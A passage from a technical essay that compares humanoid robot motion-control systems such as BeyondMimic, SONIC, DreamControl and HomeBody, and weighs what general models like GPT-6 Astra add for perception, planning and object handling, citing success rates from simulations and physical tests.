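The training data mattered even more for some tasks. With a diffusion model trained only on AMASS, the resulting policies succeeded in 98.5% of simulated attempts at picking up an object and punching, but in only 3% of attempts at opening a drawer and picking something up from a deep squat. Adding about 4,600 sequences from Nymeria, another collection that includes people using drawers and cabinets, raised the success rate on those last two tasks to 86%. BeyondMimic's guidance probably depends on its training data in the same way.

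With the full data, success rates for the eight tasks ranged from 91% to 100%, each over 100 randomised simulations. The average distance between the intended and actual point of contact was 2 to 8 centimetres. Harithas and colleagues demonstrated skills on a physical G1 but measured the success rates only in simulation. They trained the diffusion model on one H100 GPU and each policy on one smaller A6000.

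### Choosing an approach

None of these papers tests BeyondMimic's diffusion stage against its own method. Luo and colleagues compared SONIC only with the tracker, *Heracles* borrowed the design of the tracker's inputs for some of its baselines, and SuperMimic reuses the tracking reward. Zhang and colleagues argue that taking motor commands directly from a diffusion process may pass on flaws in the generated motion and make the robot unstable. Kalaria and colleagues call BeyondMimic's guidance "coarse" and note that it doesn't account for objects or long-range planning. The criticism about objects and planning follows from what the model predicts, but the one about stability needs to be tested, for example by running both systems on the same G1 with the same recordings and obstacle layouts.

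Until someone runs one, the choice has to rest mainly on what each system accepts and what it needs to train.

| System | Motion data | What a user can specify afterwards | What needs more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondMimic, November version | About 2.5 hours | A cost on the robot's own movement | Movements unlike the recordings |
| SONIC | 611 hours | Speed, style, poses, video, text or music | Handling objects by itself |
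| Zhang and colleagues | About 1 hour | A direction across varied ground | New types of obstacle |
| DreamControl's successor | About 29,600 short sequences | The position of an object, within the trained range | Every new task |

BeyondMimic is most useful when goals are hard to predict but easy to write as formulas. A researcher who wants the robot to approach a door while keeping its left hand low can add one term to the cost function and try it within minutes. SONIC would need a motion that already keeps the hand low during the approach, and DreamControl would need a new policy.

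When a robot will repeat a task thousands of times, the added precision is worth a training run. For opening the same kind of drawer all day, DreamControl's approach makes more sense, because its policy practises the contact with the handle and learns from failures. For similar reasons, a system like that of Zhang and colleagues is better suited to stairs and boxes.

A large tracker is the better choice for covering a wide range of motions, especially when a person or another model can supply the motion. In teleoperation, for example, the operator's body provides the reference, so no cost function is needed. A laboratory can start from SONIC's released model or, for flat ground, train a tracker in a few hours with SuperMimic's method.

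The computing needed to train large trackers is therefore less of a drawback than it was when SONIC appeared. The computing needed on the robot may matter more. SONIC's policy takes 1 to 2 milliseconds on the G1's onboard computer, and its planner takes about 12. Zhang and colleagues needed an additional computer on the robot's back for a diffusion model that uses only two denoising steps. BeyondMimic's August model used 20 steps and ran on a computer away from the robot. DreamControl avoids this demand because its diffusion model finishes running before the robot starts moving.

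## What a general-purpose humanoid would still need

The systems compared so far differ mainly in how they move a robot's body. Someone who asks a household robot to fetch their medicine also expects it to understand the request, remember where the medicine is, open the drawer, grip a small bottle and try again if the bottle slips. BeyondMimic supplies the walking and balance for such an errand. Its model receives no camera images or language, and its trajectories contain no objects and last less than a second. Other software could fill some of these gaps much more easily than the rest.

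### Athletic and manual ability

Humanoids are now better at running than at most work with their hands. At the second World Humanoid Robot Games, in Beijing in August 2026, a Tiangong Ultra robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds and an Honor Lightning robot ran it in 9.47, both faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58. *The Robots Beat Usain Bolt, Then Met Their Match* (Gil, 2026) reports that another Tiangong Ultra won the 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, nearly five seconds faster than the human record.

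The Games also had eight events for dexterous hands, such as opening lids, connecting cables and picking up beans with tweezers. Gil presents fine handling as the robots' weak point but gives no scores to show how large the gap is. Robots had to run, dance and play football autonomously, but in the events based on jobs, a team could control its robot remotely for half credit. This suggests indirectly that most robots could not do the jobs alone. However, the rules also allowed remote control in kickboxing, weightlifting and jumping, so it was not limited to events that depend on skilled hands.

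BeyondMimic provides athletic movement but not hand control. The G1's 29 joints are six in each leg, three in the waist and seven in each arm, with none in the fingers. The model can bring a wrist to a door handle, but another system has to close the hand.

Manual ability varies widely from task to task. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026, can control a robot arm without robot-specific training. *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), a Chinese press report by 数智前线, describes tests in which the model put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece in only two.

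The Astra models are also improving quickly at controlling robots. The robotics company XDOF runs a benchmark of 16 tasks for physical two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each. Astra's average success rate was 19.6%, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 41.2% two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed to spread out the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

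A robot built for housework can do far better on a single kind of job. According to figures from the company Sunday, reported by humanoid.guide, its robot folded 99.1% of 785 garments in homes it had not seen before. Robots still lack reliability across many manual tasks, and combining that reliability with a walking body is even harder. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls a whole humanoid with one model, but its dexterity still lags (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*).

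### Seeing and catching a box

Sight should be one of the easier abilities to add to BeyondMimic. BeyondMimic's cost functions stay the same whether positions come from motion capture or the robot's own sensors, and OneSteer already uses lidar to steer a G1.

Handling objects is a more fundamental problem, because a held object changes what the motors have to do, and BeyondMimic's recordings come from simulated robots with empty hands.

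Researchers from the University of Washington, Stanford, the University of Southern California and other institutions trained a system called Reflex to catch boxes with a Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot uses only onboard sensors and has about a second to see a thrown box, move to meet it, and trap it between its forearms and torso. Radar Digital's *Unitree G1 humanoid robot catches boxes with AI* reports the results from the October 2026 paper alongside those of three people who faced similar throws.

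| Throwing distance | Physical G1 (20 throws each) | People (60 throws each) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 65% | 85% |
| 5 m | 40% | 68.3% |
| 7 m | 15% | 28.3% |

Each of the robot's rates comes from 20 throws and could be off by about 20 percentage points, so any single row is weak evidence. But the robot did worse at all three distances.

The policy first learned to catch a box in simulation, with exact information about it. The researchers then made that information incomplete and delayed, and finally trained a visual model to extract it from the robot's colour and depth camera. The camera is on the torso, so its view shifts whenever the robot moves, and the arms can hide the box just before contact.

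A single image shows where the box is but not where it is going. When the researchers removed the earlier images, the simulated catch rate fell from 85.2% to 49.6% for throws at the middle of the robot, and from 66.6% to 26.8% for throws to the side. With the full sequence of images, the system caught 85.7% of 3,840 simulated throws, almost as many as a version that received exact information about the box (87.9%).

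In simulation, having to see the box lowered the robot's success rate by only about two percentage points. The physical robot did worse, catching 45% of the larger boxes and only 20% of the smaller ones. Real camera images, real contact or both could explain the lower rates. Contact was certainly part of the problem, since the robot reached some boxes but could not hold them.

Human recordings contain no forces, but a robot can still learn to handle contact by practising the recorded motions in a simulator, as BeyondMimic's trackers did to learn how hard to push against the floor. The same approach could work for boxes and bottles, and DreamControl trains in roughly this way. Household objects are harder because they vary more than flat floors do in weight, shape, stiffness and grip, and each of these affects how the robot has to move.

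### HomeBody in an unfamiliar kitchen

HomeBody (September 2026) supplies much of what BeyondMimic leaves out. It connects a G1 to GPT-6 Astra, which acts as a vision-language model (one that takes in images as well as text). Huh and colleagues wanted to find out whether such a model could direct a robot's skills itself, without the additional trained network that usually turns the model's decisions into commands.

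The robot first explores the kitchen. Astra chooses where it should go, and the system saves camera images, wide-angle iPhone video, lidar scans and the robot's joint positions. Astra uses these to build a copy of the room in a simulator.

The simulated copy of the room gives the robot a spatial memory. A photograph of a medicine bottle does not tell the robot how far to walk to reach it. HomeBody therefore aligns its live lidar map with the simulated room and links each saved image to the place where the robot took it, according to 雷峰网's *GPT-6 丝滑「上身」宇树 G1，斯坦福把机器人控制链封装成了一套「专属 API」*, a Chinese trade-press account. Astra can then recognise a drawer in an old image, and the robot can walk back to it.

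Huh and colleagues show two tasks. In one, a person asks the robot to gather the coffee bags in the middle of the kitchen and throw away any milk and orange juice cartons that have gone bad. The robot makes repeated trips across the room, and its view changes each time, so it has to keep track of what it has already done. In the other, a person says they forgot their medicine and asks the robot to get it and throw out a bad carton. The medicine is out of sight in a drawer, which the robot finds from its saved images. It opens the drawer with its right hand, takes out the medicine and hands it over, then discards the carton with its left hand.

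Astra chooses from five skills and never controls the joints. The skills are navigating, picking up, placing, opening a drawer and picking something out of a drawer. To pick up a carton, Astra marks a point on the current camera image and specifies which hand to use. Software on a nearby laptop then outlines the object at that point, measures its depth with a stereo camera, works out a grasp and plans a path for the arm. It checks all the space the arm would sweep through for collisions. As the hand approaches, the software keeps tracking the object and correcting the path, because the robot's body and camera are also moving.

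Opening a drawer involves the whole body. The robot lines itself up with the handle, hooks it and walks backwards, because if it pulled with its arm alone, it would soon run out of reach or lose its balance. AMO, a controller separate from BeyondMimic, coordinates the legs and torso.

The evidence for HomeBody is a set of video demonstrations with no reported success rates, so it shows that the robot can find the medicine but not how often it would. The robot needs a retry in the drawer-opening clip, and the clip of it taking an object out of the drawer plays at 14 times normal speed, then at four times. 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026) also mentions the small number of skills and the pauses while the robot waits for Astra. According to 雷峰网, overheating hand motors, limited arm reach and hardware durability restrict longer jobs.

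### Choosing a skill or writing a cost

A BeyondMimic cost function steers the robot's movement for as long as it is switched on. Unlike a skill in HomeBody, it doesn't end in success or failure, so other software has to detect when the robot has arrived and select what it does next.

Cost functions allow more flexibility in how the robot moves. HomeBody's navigation skill takes only a destination and a point to face, so making the robot keep one hand low on the way would require changing the skill. BeyondMimic would need only an extra term in its cost function.

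Neither system can handle a new kind of contact so easily. 雷峰网 points out that without a wiping skill, HomeBody's robot can't wipe a table, whatever instruction Astra is given. BeyondMimic could move a hand back and forth across the table, but wiping also depends on how hard the hand presses, and BeyondMimic's trajectories don't include that force.

One small test suggests that predefined motions can limit how well a language model controls a robot. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested Astra on a two-armed robot from Trossen. Astra succeeded 25% of the time on a simple test when it had to choose predefined motions from text descriptions, and 90% of the time on a harder test when it controlled the movement from camera images. HomeBody's skills are less rigid than those motions, because Astra chooses the target from an image and local software corrects the approach.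 The result is still a reason to prefer a motion layer that accepts a continuous range of goals, as BeyondMimic does.

BeyondMimic and HomeBody might also work together. HomeBody can carry out a skill with any control method that accepts the same inputs. For navigation, BeyondMimic's waypoint cost already uses a target position. It has no term for the direction the robot should face, but a user could add one because the model predicts the orientation of the robot's root. HomeBody's lidar map could replace motion capture as the source of the robot's position, at least at walking speed.

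Opening a drawer would be a harder test. Two cost functions could keep the robot's hand at the handle while its body moves backwards, but the drawer would also pull on the hand, and BeyondMimic's training recordings contain no such pull.

Astra could perhaps write the cost functions, which would let people give BeyondMimic instructions in ordinary language. In a related benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models control a simulated G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises every task five times, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and is then tested on ten new scenes. A cost function is a short piece of code, so a model could improve one during practice in the same way. Testing each cost function in simulation first would be safer, because a misplaced minus sign could send the robot towards an obstacle.

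### Long tasks and mistakes

A task that takes minutes consists of many steps, so small failure rates compound. If tidying a kitchen takes 20 steps, each using a skill that works 95% of the time, the robot would complete the whole job only 36% of the time. If it could notice each failure and retry once with the same chance of success, it would complete the job 95% of the time. Recovering from mistakes can therefore matter more than a modest improvement in any one skill.

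HomeBody recovers from failures at two levels. If the hand closes without touching the object, the picking skill can try a different grasp or move the robot's feet and plan again, up to a fixed number of attempts. If they all fail, it reports the reason to Astra, which can look again, choose another object or change the order of the work.

BeyondMimic recovers well from one kind of mistake, losing its balance. Its August model withstood every push in the simulated walking test. But it would keep walking after dropping a cup, because neither its history nor its predictions include the cup. A planner could monitor the task and give the model a new cost function when something goes wrong, much as Astra calls another skill.

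Robots that rely on separate controllers joined together can be unreliable. Researchers combined Reflex with a second controller so that the G1 could catch a box, carry it, hand it to a person and return to where it started. The robot completed the whole sequence in five of 20 attempts.

Navigation is also unreliable. *LIVIN* (2026) places a simulated G1 in digital replicas of real, lived-in homes and gives it route instructions. GPT-6 Astra, the best overall of the navigation methods tested, succeeded only 41.48% of the time. A waypoint planner for BeyondMimic would make similar errors, however well the robot walked.

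Speed is another reason to keep planning separate from movement. In one test that 数智前线 describes, Astra took 18.56 seconds to make a single decision. BeyondMimic's August model could generate more than 900 trajectories in that time. Putting a pen in a pen holder took Astra four hours and cost $55. A robot arm on a table can wait for its next instruction, but a humanoid mid-step cannot, so it needs some kind of fast controller even if Astra's successors are much better at planning.

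### A foundation, or the easier half

Liao and colleagues call BeyondMimic a "practical foundation" for general whole-body control. On this view, perception and planning can be built on top of a robot's existing ability to move well. In their survey, Gu, Sreenath and colleagues likewise see the field's current direction as groundwork for "humanoid generalists", though they list safety and human-level capability among the open problems.

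Han Zheng, who runs a Chinese robotics start-up, expects a similar division of labour, with general models interpreting the surroundings and breaking a task into steps while lower-level models grasp, move and insert. He says the lower-level skills must work reliably when objects and places change, or even a good plan will fail. *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子* (母, 2026) reports his remarks from a conference in Shanghai in September 2026.

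Xu Huazhe, the founder of another robotics company, told the same conference that complex physical interaction was the last area where specialised robotics firms held an advantage. In his company's tests, GPT-6 could pick up a chopstick, turn it and hand it over, but could not push an object with chopsticks, stack boxes or fold clothes. Xu concluded that general models can partly solve seeing, locating and reaching, but cannot yet account for how objects respond to force. Both founders were discussing general models and robots, not BeyondMimic, and the value of their companies depends on what such models can do. Xu's argument still applies directly to BeyondMimic, because its recordings contain neither objects nor the forces between them and a hand.

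Progress since then makes it less likely that tasks involving contact will stay out of reach for long. GPT-6.2 Astra managed the knot and T-shirt tasks two months later. Benjie Holson, who set a series of everyday challenges for robots, told Scientific American that robots had completed almost all of them within three months. He had expected the hardest to take a year or more. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, predicts that GPT-7 could completely solve robot intelligence, according to 数智前线.

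This progress isn't evidence that motion recordings supply manual skill. Astra's gains came from a general model with no robot-specific training, and Reflex learned to hold boxes by practising with boxes. The evidence favours Xu on this point, but it also supports a reusable motion layer, since HomeBody needs one to pull a drawer open without falling over. HomeBody's designers chose AMO for that layer, although three of them had worked on BeyondMimic. AMO's training helps the legs and torso adjust when the arms have to reach unusual positions, which is more useful for opening a drawer than acrobatic skills such as cartwheels.

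The harder question is whether researchers can add object handling to a finished motion layer or must train the two together. *OpenHLM* trains them together, using one policy that turns instructions and camera images into movements of every joint. After training on laboratory data and 20 outdoor demonstrations, its humanoid did cleaning work outdoors without motion capture. HomeBody shows that separate layers can also work, at least for a few slow tasks.

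Replacing AMO with BeyondMimic's model in HomeBody's kitchen would test this. If the robot opened the drawer as reliably as it does with AMO, BeyondMimic's wider range of movement would be an advantage for household work. If a stiff drawer pulled the robot off balance, the motion layer would have to be retrained with objects in the robot's hands.
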